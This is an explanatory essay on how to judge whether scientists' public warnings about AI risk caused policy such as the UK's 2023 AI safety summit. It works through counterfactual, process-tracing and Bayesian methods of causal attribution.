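# Did scientists' warnings about AI change policy? How to judge the evidence

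## What is claimed when scientists' statements are credited with AI policy?

Since March 2023, artificial intelligence researchers have signed a series of public warnings about extreme risks from AI, including loss of control over AI systems, AI-assisted weapons and human extinction. Over the same period, governments have held international summits on AI safety, founded institutes to test AI models and passed laws that cover the most capable ones. Much of this resembles what the signatories asked for. It is less clear whether the warnings helped cause it or whether governments would have done roughly the same without them, given that ChatGPT was in the news and some AI companies were asking for rules themselves.

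A *consensus statement* is a short public text on AI risk signed by many recognised researchers, though the whole field may not agree with it. *Policy uptake* means that a government did something the signatories asked for, whatever its reason. *Attribution* is the claim that, without the statement, the policy would not have happened, or not in that form or at that time. *Contribution* is the weaker claim that the statement was one of several causes that together produced the policy. Judging attribution requires estimating a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the statement if all else had stayed the same.

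### The statements

The first in the series was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it was launched publicly a week later.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, followed with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern machine learning who hold the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

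Bengio, Hinton and colleagues moved from warning about AI to proposing a programme in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). They first circulated the paper in October 2023 as "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", and *Science* published it in May 2024. Meanwhile, the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS) had begun bringing together Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, each with its own statement. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, dates the Beijing statement to 11 March 2024 in its entry *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes three proposals from the Venice meeting in September 2024, the first of them for international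 agreements on emergency preparedness.

Two larger campaigns began in 2025. In the first, diplomats and former heads of state joined the scientists. Its organisers launched it during the UN General Assembly with the Global Call for AI Red Lines press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The second came from the Future of Life Institute and concerned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories early on, and the institute's site now shows 134,015. In 2026 the institute added a declaration against a race to replace human beings with AI.

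| Date | Text | Organiser | Leading signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4; failing that, a government moratorium |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority; no specific measure |
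| October 2023; *Science*, May 2024 | "Managing AI Risks" paper | The 25 authors | Bengio and colleagues, among them Hinton, Andrew Yao, Russell and Daniel Kahneman | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use; regulators with power to license and halt frontier systems |
| 2023 to 2025 | IDAIS statements (Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai) | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Yao, Hinton, Bengio | International cooperation; red lines for AI development (Beijing); emergency preparedness agreements (Venice) |
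| 22 September 2025 | Red lines call | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Former heads of state, Nobel laureates, Ahmet Üzümcü | An international agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 |
| 2025 (22 September on the organiser's page) | Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 names | No development of superintelligence before broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support |
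| 24 March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Listed by the Future of Life Institute | A broad coalition | AI that serves people and does not replace them or concentrate power |

The letters' requests differ too much for the letters to share credit for a policy as a group, but commentators still blur them together. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of generative AI, groups the warnings of 2023 under the name "The Pause letters", although the May text does not mention a pause. The paper also relays a complaint that some leading signatories ran the companies that could have paused. That complaint fits the chief executives who signed in May better than most of the March signatories, and the May statement contained no request directed specifically at the executives' companies.

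### What the organisers claim

The Future of Life Institute claimed results within weeks of its open letter. Jones (2023) wrote in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, under the heading "Open Letter Impact!", that the letter "continues to have a policy and cultural impact" and gave examples. Twelve members of the European Parliament, "spurred on" by the letter, had called for a global summit and for rules on foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) in the EU's AI Act. The leaders of three international standards bodies had cited the letter in a call for wider participation in technical standards. Members of a US Senate subcommittee had discussed it with witnesses at a hearing, and the press had covered it heavily.

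(A small warning for anyone who builds timelines from pages like this one: the newsletter carries the date 31 March 2023, yet it links to a policy brief that the institute dates to 12 April.)

In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff wrote that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had "leveraged our letter" to hurry member states along with its AI ethics principles. The letter may well have helped UNESCO promote these principles, but UNESCO already had them, so the letter can't be credited with the principles themselves. Elsewhere in the FAQs, staff more carefully claimed a contribution, writing that the letter had "added to momentum".

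By September 2023 no large developer had paused. Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, told Euronews that it had not expected such a response. Hurst, in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, listed the letter's apparent results: wide press coverage, new urgency in governments, a Senate hearing that cited the letter and a formal reply from the European Parliament. Brakel also said that the institute's staff had argued "from the very beginning", when the European Commission first proposed the AI Act and the model in question was GPT-3, that the law had to cover systems of this kind. This weakens the institute's best example, because when twelve parliamentarians asked for such rules in 2023, the cause could have been the letter, the institute's two years of lobbying, the arrival of ChatGPT, or some mixture.

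The Center for AI Safety made the bolder claim. Its year-end review, *AISN #28* (2023), credits the extinction statement with having "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK", and cites three reactions as evidence. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, when asked about the statement, said that AI was a very powerful technology whose risks had to be mitigated first. The President of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in her State of the Union address.

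These reactions show that the statement reached people at the top of government, which most open letters don't. But the review doesn't describe what these leaders thought before, so the reactions don't show that anyone's thinking changed. Jean-Pierre was answering a question, and her quoted answer doesn't mention extinction. The most impressive of the three reactions came from Brussels, but the claim is about Washington and London.

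The list of signatories also doesn't show whom the leaders were listening to. Besides scientists, it included Altman of OpenAI, who in the same year, as Hurst notes, urged American politicians to set up an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. It also included Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US House of Representatives. A politician who took the statement seriously may have been responding to the scientists, to the chief executives or to a colleague.

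The center's reviews also credit it with advice and lobbying. In 2023 it advised the British government's AI task force on the science track of the UK summit. In 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), its Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and helped to secure congressional funding for AI safety. This work could have succeeded even if nobody in government had read the extinction statement, and the center has little reason to separate the effects of the two in a year-end review that closes with an appeal for donations.

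The scientists' dialogues provide even weaker evidence. After the Beijing meeting, the participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but officials who were only being polite to distinguished visitors would have responded in much the same way.

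### Five claims inside the word "influence"

The organisers' lists combine effects of very different sizes. A statement might lead officials to take up a subject they had ignored, describe it differently, copy a provision into a rule, act sooner than planned, or adopt something that would otherwise have failed. Each effect needs its own evidence, since proof of one does little to establish the others.

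To show that a statement put a subject on the agenda, one has to know what was on the agenda before and who raised the new item. A mention of the statement isn't enough. Members discussed the pause letter at the Senate hearing reported in the institute's newsletter, but the hearing was about AI and machine learning in defence. Presumably the letter wasn't the reason they met, and they discussed it because it was in the news.

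Claims about framing concern how officials understand a subject they may already have been discussing. The Center for AI Safety makes such a claim when it writes that the statement moved extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming cranky. Officials' wording is useful evidence here because comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war is fairly distinctive. The Commission President's speech is some evidence of a change in framing. A proper test would check her and her colleagues' speeches from before and after May 2023 to see whether the comparison was new and whether it lasted.

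The extinction statement cannot have supplied the content of any rule, because it contains no specific proposals. The pause letter calls for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability and public money for safety research. Bengio and colleagues went into far more detail. But many of these ideas were already in circulation. They recommend safety cases, for example, in which a developer sets out a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, because aviation, medical devices and defence software already use them. To credit their paper with a clause in a law, a researcher would want some feature of the clause with no earlier source, or successive drafts in which the clause appears only after the drafters had read the paper.

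A statement can also bring forward a decision that was coming anyway. This claim is modest and often plausible, but hard to prove, because governments seldom publish when they would otherwise have acted. The useful evidence is a timetable from before the statement and a record of somebody changing it.

Adoption is the hardest of the five claims to establish. It requires evidence of who could have blocked the measure, which of them were undecided and why they decided as they did. Hurst reports that the European Parliament's 2023 vote on the AI Act was 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. For the pause letter to have decided that vote, at least 236 members would have to have voted yes instead of no because of it, and nobody claims this. The letter might still have affected the text they voted on, but that would be a claim about content, and the drafts would have to support it.

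Nearly all the evidence the organisers offer concerns agenda and framing. Their evidence on content is the twelve parliamentarians, though Brakel complicates that example. On timing, there is UNESCO's appeal for faster progress, but nothing shows whether member states sped up. There is almost no evidence on adoption.

### What a signature shows

When officials take notice of a consensus statement, they are responding in part to the number and standing of its signatories, so it matters what those people meant by signing. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the pause letter. Both authors were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the study is a course paper without peer review. They sent 143 messages, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early ones from MIT. Thirty-seven people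 contributed, 21 of them in conversation. The authors admit that a response rate of about a quarter leaves plenty of room for bias, but the answers are specific, and the interviewees approved the way the paper represented them.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears but worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or careless engineering. Benjamin Rosman, who works on machine learning in Johannesburg, said that you weigh such a text up, and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe", which the paper took to be the common view.

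Some signatories wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, some wanted to reach the public, and many had regulators in mind. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. The way the letter was written helps explain why signatories' aims differed from its text. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and the institute states that the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign.

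A signature on the pause letter therefore shows that someone was willing to support caution publicly, but it is poor evidence that they wanted a pause. The signatures could still have affected policy, because a minister could have acted on the belief that a thousand experts were demanding a pause, even though that belief was mostly false. But their weakness as evidence of what the signatories wanted counts against the idea that a government which regulated was following "the scientists' advice". The interviewees all wanted significant regulation, but their proposals ranged from limits on public access to controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Most of them would not have judged the letter by whether the pause happened. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy with its side effects on public attention even if the moratorium failed.

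The signature totals are also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec wrote of more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, whereas the Future of Life Institute now displays 31,810. The institute acknowledged that, in the first days, pranksters added people who had never signed. The Center for AI Safety dealt with forgery by confirming its signatories by email or personal contact. The larger problem is that even a verified list does not show how many researchers declined to sign, or how many the organisers never asked. A survey with a defined sample would supply both numbers. *Measuring the Machine* reports a survey that found 59 per cent support among 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States, but it covered the general public rather than researchers.

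Scientific consensus in the stricter sense requires more than a survey. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines it as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who meet repeatedly in working groups to seek agreement through discussion, without voting. Outsiders review the drafts, and where the experts cannot agree, they report the disagreement on a fixed scale of likelihood. Bommasani found no established process of this kind for AI policy. He was arguing that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, should start one, and he wrote before the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI. In his view, even the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, gathers evidence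 but does not form a consensus. He counts the "Managing AI Risks" paper among several inroads by small coalitions of experts.

That paper's abstract supports his point. Bengio and colleagues call it a "short consensus paper" a few lines after observing that researchers lack consensus on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The consensus was among the paper's 25 authors. The Center for AI Safety had a more modest aim for its extinction statement, which a list of names could achieve: to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. After May 2023, a minister could no longer assume that only cranks worried about extinction, but still did not know whether the worried researchers made up a tenth of their field or most of it.

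## How can anyone establish what caused a single policy decision?

Social scientists usually look for causes by comparing many cases. To find out whether a training course raises wages, they can offer places to randomly chosen applicants and compare their earnings a year later with those of the applicants turned away. They can't do this with AI policy. A government founds its first AI institute only once, and no one can observe what it would have done if scientists had kept quiet.

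Comparing countries also provides weak evidence. There are few decisions to compare, and the countries that made them differ in wealth, party politics and the number of AI companies they host, so several explanations will fit equally well. Governments also copy each other, so nine of ten similar laws may be imitations of the first. Because the consensus statements were public, ministers everywhere could read them at the same time, leaving no unexposed countries for comparison. Comparing one country before and after a statement is difficult too, because ChatGPT, the statements and the companies' own calls for regulation all arrived within months of each other. Researchers can run experiments on how officials respond to expert advice, but the results describe officials in general and can't establish what happened in one ministry in a particular month.

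The remaining approach is more like investigating an accident. The investigator needs a clear idea of what would count as a cause, and then a way to weigh the evidence.

### What counts as a cause

Attribution rests on a definition of cause that the American philosopher David Lewis worked out in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

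Lewis held that when we imagine an event not happening, we should keep history as it was until just before the event. To judge what an open letter such as the 22-word extinction statement caused, we therefore imagine that the scientists were just as worried and still briefed ministers in private, but did not publish the statement. If we also imagined that they weren't worried, and so never gave the briefings, we would credit the statement with everything their worry achieved by other routes.

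Policy also depends partly on luck. Lewis allowed for this in a later version of his theory, in which a cause need only make its effect much more probable than it would otherwise have been. A statement that raised a rule's chance of adoption from slim to good was a cause of the rule, even if the rule might have been adopted without it.

Lewis's definition fails when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suppose a ministry receives a scientists' statement and a memo from its own security service, both asking for the same clause, and either would have persuaded it. Removing either one would leave the clause in place, so by Lewis's definition the clause depended on neither. That is hard to accept, since something produced it. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgements about them. This leaves a problem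 for anyone studying 2023, when scientists and AI companies were both asking governments for rules. Philosophers have since built more elaborate counterfactual definitions, but Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even these get some of the standard cases wrong.

Courts have to rule on causation, and their usual test in Britain and the United States is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. But when two culpable people each do enough to cause the harm alone, courts hold both liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Presumably judges don't want two wrongdoers to avoid liability by blaming each other. That reason doesn't apply to policy, because failing to credit a letter for a decision does nobody comparable harm.

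A different approach starts from the fact that causes work in combination. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, took the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since without flammable material nearby nothing would have caught. But it belonged to a set of conditions that together were sufficient, and the rest of that set would not have been enough without it. Mackie's name for this is an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, the outcome happens if and only if

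(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is everything that had to be in place alongside it, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could have started. For AI policy, A might be a consensus statement and X a worried public, a minister looking for a subject and a finance ministry that didn't object. An investigator can have good reason to think that A mattered without being able to list everything in X, which is fortunate, because nobody ever can.

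However, Mackie's account does not by itself make A a cause when the outcome is overdetermined. To call A the cause on a particular occasion, he also required that no other sufficient set of conditions was present. If two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, neither bullet meets that requirement. Mackie thought this matched ordinary speech, in which people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, but he allowed that they could adopt a rule that counts both as causes.

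Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, proposed such a rule. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts how he built on Mackie and others to define a cause as a necessary element in a sufficient set. An element can be a cause even when other sufficient sets are present, so each bullet counts. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) judged Wright's work the most successful and influential recent work on the subject.

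Contribution, as opposed to attribution, is best understood in Wright's sense. The drawback is that a statement can then contribute to a policy that would have happened without it. In the invented ministry with two persuasive documents, both contributed, though either would have been enough alone. A historian explaining the clause will want to mention both, but a donor deciding whether to pay for another letter should care much more about what would have happened without the existing one.

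Mackie also noticed that a causal question is incomplete until one states the comparison. ChatGPT is an obvious candidate for why a country regulated AI in 2023 when it had not in 2021. But it doesn't explain why the country regulated when its neighbour didn't, because the neighbour had ChatGPT too. The neighbour could also read the consensus statements. So a statement might help explain why a country acted when it did, but explaining why that country acted and another didn't requires a local factor as well, such as a minister who was persuaded by the statement.

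### Tracing the process

Lewis's answer to a related puzzle is more useful in practice. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The dictator would have died anyway, but it is still clear who killed him, because a chain of events runs from the first assassin's trigger, through the bullet's flight, to the dictator's death, and no such chain starts from the second assassin. Someone investigating a policy can look for the intermediate events that connect a warning to the decision.

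Political scientists call this *process tracing*. They write out each step by which a supposed cause would have produced the outcome, and then look for the traces that each step should have left. Take an invented case. In May, scientists publish a statement asking governments to make AI developers report their largest training runs. In November, a ministry issues a rule with a reporting clause. If the statement contributed, something like this must have happened:

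1. Someone working on the rule read the statement or heard about it.
2. That person raised the reporting idea with colleagues.
3. Somebody with authority over the text told the drafters to put it in.
4. The clause survived objections from other departments and from companies.
5. The minister signed the rule with the clause still there.

Most of these steps would leave a record, such as an email, a dated draft or a letter of complaint. The researcher has to write out the rival chains of events just as carefully. Perhaps a cloud company suggested the clause because it already kept such records and its competitors did not, or perhaps the drafters copied a neighbouring country. Someone who looks only for the statement's chain will usually find a few traces of it, because busy ministries produce documents about almost everything.

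Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, distinguished four tests by whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

*Straw-in-the-wind* evidence meets neither standard. In the invented case, the minister warns in a July speech that humanity could lose control of AI, a phrase that also appears in the statement. This fits the claim, but by July many people were saying similar things. Several independent pieces of such evidence can together strengthen the claim, though a single one is never decisive.

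A *hoop test* is one that a claim has to pass, although passing doesn't prove it. If the ministry added the reporting clause because of the statement, the clause should be missing from the drafts written before May. Finding it in an April draft would rule out the claim. If it first appears in June, the claim is still possible, but so is the theory about the cloud company.

Hoop tests are often less conclusive than they look. Mahoney, who writes on the logic of process tracing, points out that when the evidence is in considerable doubt, hoop tests and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind. Here the doubt would be about dates, because the scientists may have shown the ministry their text before they published it. The "Managing AI Risks" paper presents this problem, since it circulated for months before *Science* published it.

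A *smoking-gun test* is the reverse of a hoop test. Passing it strongly supports the claim, but failing it does not refute the claim. Suppose the minutes of a June meeting record that the head of the drafting team asked for a reporting clause and gave the statement as her reason. That would be hard to explain if the statement had played no part. If the minutes don't record this, the claim could still be true, because she may have said it in the corridor. BetterEvaluation, a site on evaluation methods, adds that failing the test still weakens the claim a little.

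*Doubly decisive* evidence establishes the claim and rules out competing explanations. For example, the ministry's file might show that officials refused the clause when the cloud company proposed it in March, refused it again when the neighbouring country adopted one in April, and accepted it in June after a note from the minister named the statement as the only new consideration. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have this kind of evidence.

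A researcher can sometimes establish the cause by combining weaker tests until only one explanation is left. But elimination works only where the explanations exclude one another, and in policy they often don't. *2019 Addendum* (2019), an update to a guide to process tracing, describes work by Zaks (2017), who identified three other ways rival explanations can be related. Proof that the cloud company lobbied for the clause would not show that the statement had no effect, since the lobbyists may have brought a copy of it to the meeting.

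### Putting numbers on the clues

The four tests are rough versions of a rule from probability theory, Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, as judged before seeing the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio, as judged after seeing the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of finding that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

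This case and its numbers are invented to illustrate the method. A researcher is testing the claim that the statement contributed to the reporting clause, and starts with odds of 1:3, or a probability of 25 per cent. Then an official quotes the statement in a speech about the rule. The researcher thinks such a quotation has a probability of 0.6 if the statement contributed and 0.3 if it did not, because officials like quoting eminent people anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, so the odds become 2:3 and the probability rises to 40 per cent.

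Later the researcher finds a minute that gives the statement as the reason officials changed the draft. Such minutes are rare even when the claim is true, so the researcher gives this one a probability of 0.2. If the claim is false, the minute could exist only if somebody misunderstood or misreported the reason for the change, so the researcher gives it a probability of 0.01. The ratio is 20, which raises the odds to 40:3 and the probability that the claim is true to about 93 per cent. The quotation was much more likely to turn up than the minute, but it shifted the odds far less, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

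The answer also depends on where the researcher started:

| Prior odds | Probability at the start | After the quotation | After the quotation and the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:99 | 1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1:9 | 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 1:3 | 25% | 40% | 93% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 67% | 98% |

People who disagreed before seeing the quotation will still disagree after it. The minute would bring most of them to agree, although someone who started at odds of a hundred to one against the claim would still think it probably false. There is no agreed way to choose the prior. The right figure would be how often an adopted measure that matches a statement's requests owes something to that statement, but nobody has counted this. The general failure rate of open letters is the wrong figure, because the clause exists and the question is how it got there.

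The same arithmetic applies to the hoop test. Suppose the chance of finding no reporting clause in the drafts before May is 0.95 if the statement contributed and 0.5 if it didn't. Passing the test, by finding no clause, raises the probability that the statement contributed from 25 to 39 per cent. Failing it, with a ratio of 0.05 to 0.5, lowers the probability to 3 per cent.

The minute is strong evidence mainly because the chance of finding it if the claim were false was put at 0.01. That figure may be reasonable for contribution, but it is much too low for attribution, because the minute could be accurate and the security service could still have supplied the clause a month later. If the chance of finding the minute when attribution is false is 0.1, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the minute raises a 40 per cent probability only to 57 per cent. So a document that nearly proves that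 a statement contributed can still leave attribution very uncertain.

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the official's quotation appears in the speech, then in a press release, a parliamentary answer, the foreword to a report and an interview. Someone who treats these as five clues, each with a ratio of 2, multiplies the odds by 32 and arrives at 91 per cent, almost as high as with the minute. But once the line was in the speech, the press office would have reused it whether or not the statement affected the rule. The repeats therefore have a ratio of about 1, and the probability should stay at 40 per cent. The researcher has to ask how probable each new item is, given everything already found. Lists of official reactions to the AI statements need the same check, because half a dozen speeches can draw on one briefing note.

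It would be a mistake to read the resulting percentages as measurements.

The inputs are guesses, and two careful people will guess differently. Writing the guesses down at least shows where they disagree, usually about how likely the evidence would have been if the claim were false.

### Why nobody can divide the credit precisely

Professional evaluators face this problem whenever a funder asks what its money achieved. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed *contribution analysis* for public programmes that cannot have a control group. The evaluator writes down the steps that should lead from the programme's activities to its intended result, known as its theory of change, and gathers the existing evidence for each step. The evaluator then drafts an account of how the programme contributed, collects more evidence where the account is weakest and revises it. Mayne thought it reasonable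 to conclude that a programme had made a difference if the theory was plausible, the activities took place, the expected steps followed and the evaluator had examined the other influences. The method does not quantify the difference.

Its weak point is that a programme can satisfy every condition except the examination of other influences and still have had no effect. An article by Holley, Carr and King in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* contains an example. They write for the Walton Family Foundation, which helped to pay for *The Widget Effect*, a 2009 report on teacher evaluation by a non-profit called the New Teacher Project. Arne Duncan, then US education secretary, cited the report in a speech soon after its release, and they call this "clear and objective evidence" that the non-profit was having an impact. The citation is evidence that the report reached Duncan. But a secretary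 who already wanted to change how schools rate teachers would have been glad to quote it too, so the likelihood ratio for any effect on his policy may be close to 1.

Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, doubt that anyone can evaluate single campaigns in this way. They compare two well-funded American campaigns that used similar strategies over many years. The campaign for health care reform ended in the law of 2010. The campaign for a cap-and-trade system to limit carbon emissions had the support of a former vice president, an Oscar-winning film and large businesses, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mostly "dumb luck". Even the successful campaign drew on so many groups and so much earlier research that no single organisation could fairly claim credit for the result, though many will always try to.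 They advise funders to stop scoring campaigns and instead judge organisations over the long run, relying on experienced people who know the politics well.

Levine admired the essay in *how to evaluate advocacy* but noted that it was "largely free of data and citations". In comments published by the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation replied that their field had advanced and that the essay had ignored a decade of tools. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluation could rarely establish precisely who made a change happen, but wrote that it could help advocates to improve. Teles and Schmitt answered that one of the recommended tools offered 43 components from which evaluators could pick as they liked, so anyone using it was exercising judgement and might as well admit it.

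*Assessing Advocacy*, by Huttner, Blau and Barkhorn, scores a campaign from 1 to 5 on nine conditions, such as an open policy window and powerful inside champions. It converts the scores into a likelihood of success with the campaign and another without it, and treats the difference as the campaign's contribution. For the coalition that won protection for 1.2 million acres of the Wyoming Range in 2009, it estimates a contribution of around 60 per cent. This method applies the counterfactual definition numerically, and it usefully makes people state what they think would have happened otherwise. But the likelihood without the campaign is still somebody's opinion, and the paper warns that such estimates generally have large margins of error.

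Even perfect estimates would not let anyone divide the credit between groups. Suppose a rule has an 80 per cent chance of passing if both scientists and companies ask for it, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. Removing either group lowers the chance by 60 percentage points, so their contributions add up to 120 points, though together they raised the chance by only 60. Now suppose the chance is 80 per cent if either group asks or both do, and 20 per cent if neither does. Removing one group changes nothing, so by this measure each contributed nothing, though together they still added 60 points. Splitting the 60 points equally would give the same answer in both cases, which would not help someone decide whether to organise another letter from scientists. If companies were already asking for the rule, the letter would raise its chance by 60 points in the first case and by nothing in the second.

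Teles and Schmitt are right about shares of credit but less convincing about single decisions. They are mainly concerned with a funder who must judge a campaign while its outcome is uncertain, whereas a researcher looking back at one clause in a rule can ask for the drafts. Their remedy doesn't help much here, because knowing that an organisation is well connected and respected makes its influence more plausible in general but doesn't show who got the clause into the text.

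### Interested witnesses and closed files

Much of the evidence about recent decisions comes from people with a stake in the answer. Teles and Schmitt observe that all advocates have strong incentives to overstate their importance. They add that asking advocates' peers only changes the bias, because rivals for the same funding underrate each other and friends are too generous. A minister may credit scientists because their names make a decision look respectable, or play them down to avoid seeming to have followed a pressure group. Companies that lobbied quietly may be happy for the scientists to take the credit.

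A likelihood ratio is more useful here than a general instruction to be sceptical. If an organiser would claim success with a probability of 0.9 when the letter worked and 0.8 when it didn't, the claim is almost no evidence that the letter worked, however sincere the organiser is. Testimony against the witness's own interest is much stronger evidence, which is why confessions are persuasive. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" beside smoking guns as a typical kind of evidence in process tracing. Mark Brakel's remark about the Future of Life Institute's earlier lobbying on the AI Act is a mild example, because it makes the institute's letter look less important but still reflects well on the institute.

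The open record favors consensus statements over other possible causes of a decision, because the statements and the speeches that quote them are meant to be public. A company's private call to a minister, a security service's memo and a scientist's confidential briefing leave traces, if any, in files that governments often keep closed for decades. Anyone working from the open record will therefore find the steps that might link a statement to a decision well documented and the other possible causes barely documented, even if those causes mattered more. Historians of earlier appeals by scientists have had declassified records to work with, which researchers studying the AI statements mostly lack.

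Whether files are open also affects what a failed search means. In the invented case, if the researcher reads the ministry's complete minutes and finds nothing about the statement, the probability that the claim is true falls only from 40 to 35 per cent, because officials rarely write such things down. If this ministry recorded the reason for every change, and a true claim therefore had a 0.9 probability of appearing in the minutes, finding nothing would cut the probability to 6 per cent. But if the minutes are closed, the researcher has learned nothing and should stay at 40. Selective release is worse than closure, because a former minister who publishes one helpful memo has chosen it from files that nobody else can read.

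Some useful evidence is available sooner. Governments publish dated consultation drafts, companies' responses to them are often public, and ministers' diaries may show who came to see them. Officials who opposed a measure and lost are worth interviewing because they have little reason to flatter the scientists and may well remember which argument they lost to.

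## How much does timing prove about the 2023 extinction statement and the UK summit?

The British summit of 2023 suits these methods well because the government published a dated document at almost every step. Eight days after the extinction statement of 30 May, prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

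Commentators soon inferred causation from this order of events. On the day of the announcement, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) begins the story with policymakers "in a state of panic" after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the one-sentence letter. The inference is natural, but much had already happened that spring.

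### What the government had decided by 24 May

The Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became Britain's AI Safety Institute, is older than the extinction statement. The government announced it in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update to its foreign and defence policy, and funded it on 24 April. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, government officials wrote mostly about economic growth, better public services and a "sovereign" British capability. They also hoped that Britain would become "a global standard bearer for AI safety".

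The extinction statement can't have caused the taskforce, which already had a name and a budget and reported directly to the prime minister five weeks before the statement came out. The pause letter passes this hoop test for the funding, because it had been public for almost four weeks when the government announced the money. But a government acting on that letter is unlikely to have described the taskforce's job as accelerating the country's AI capability.

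On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's readout, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security "to existential threats". The government added that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour, as the G7 had just agreed, and that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion".

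Six days before the statement, the government had already written about existential risk and its wish to lead other countries. It had not mentioned a summit, but that is only weak evidence that it had no plan for one, because a prime minister about to visit the White House would probably have saved the announcement for the trip.

### The eight days from statement to announcement

Sunak quickly promised to look carefully at the statement, doing so as he shared it online, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He also told broadcasters on the Tuesday, apparently the day the statement came out, that he wanted to reassure people who were worried by it. As evidence that he was dealing with the problem, he listed things that were already done or scheduled: the previous week's meeting with the company heads, his talks at the G7, and a discussion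 of AI with President Biden the following week.

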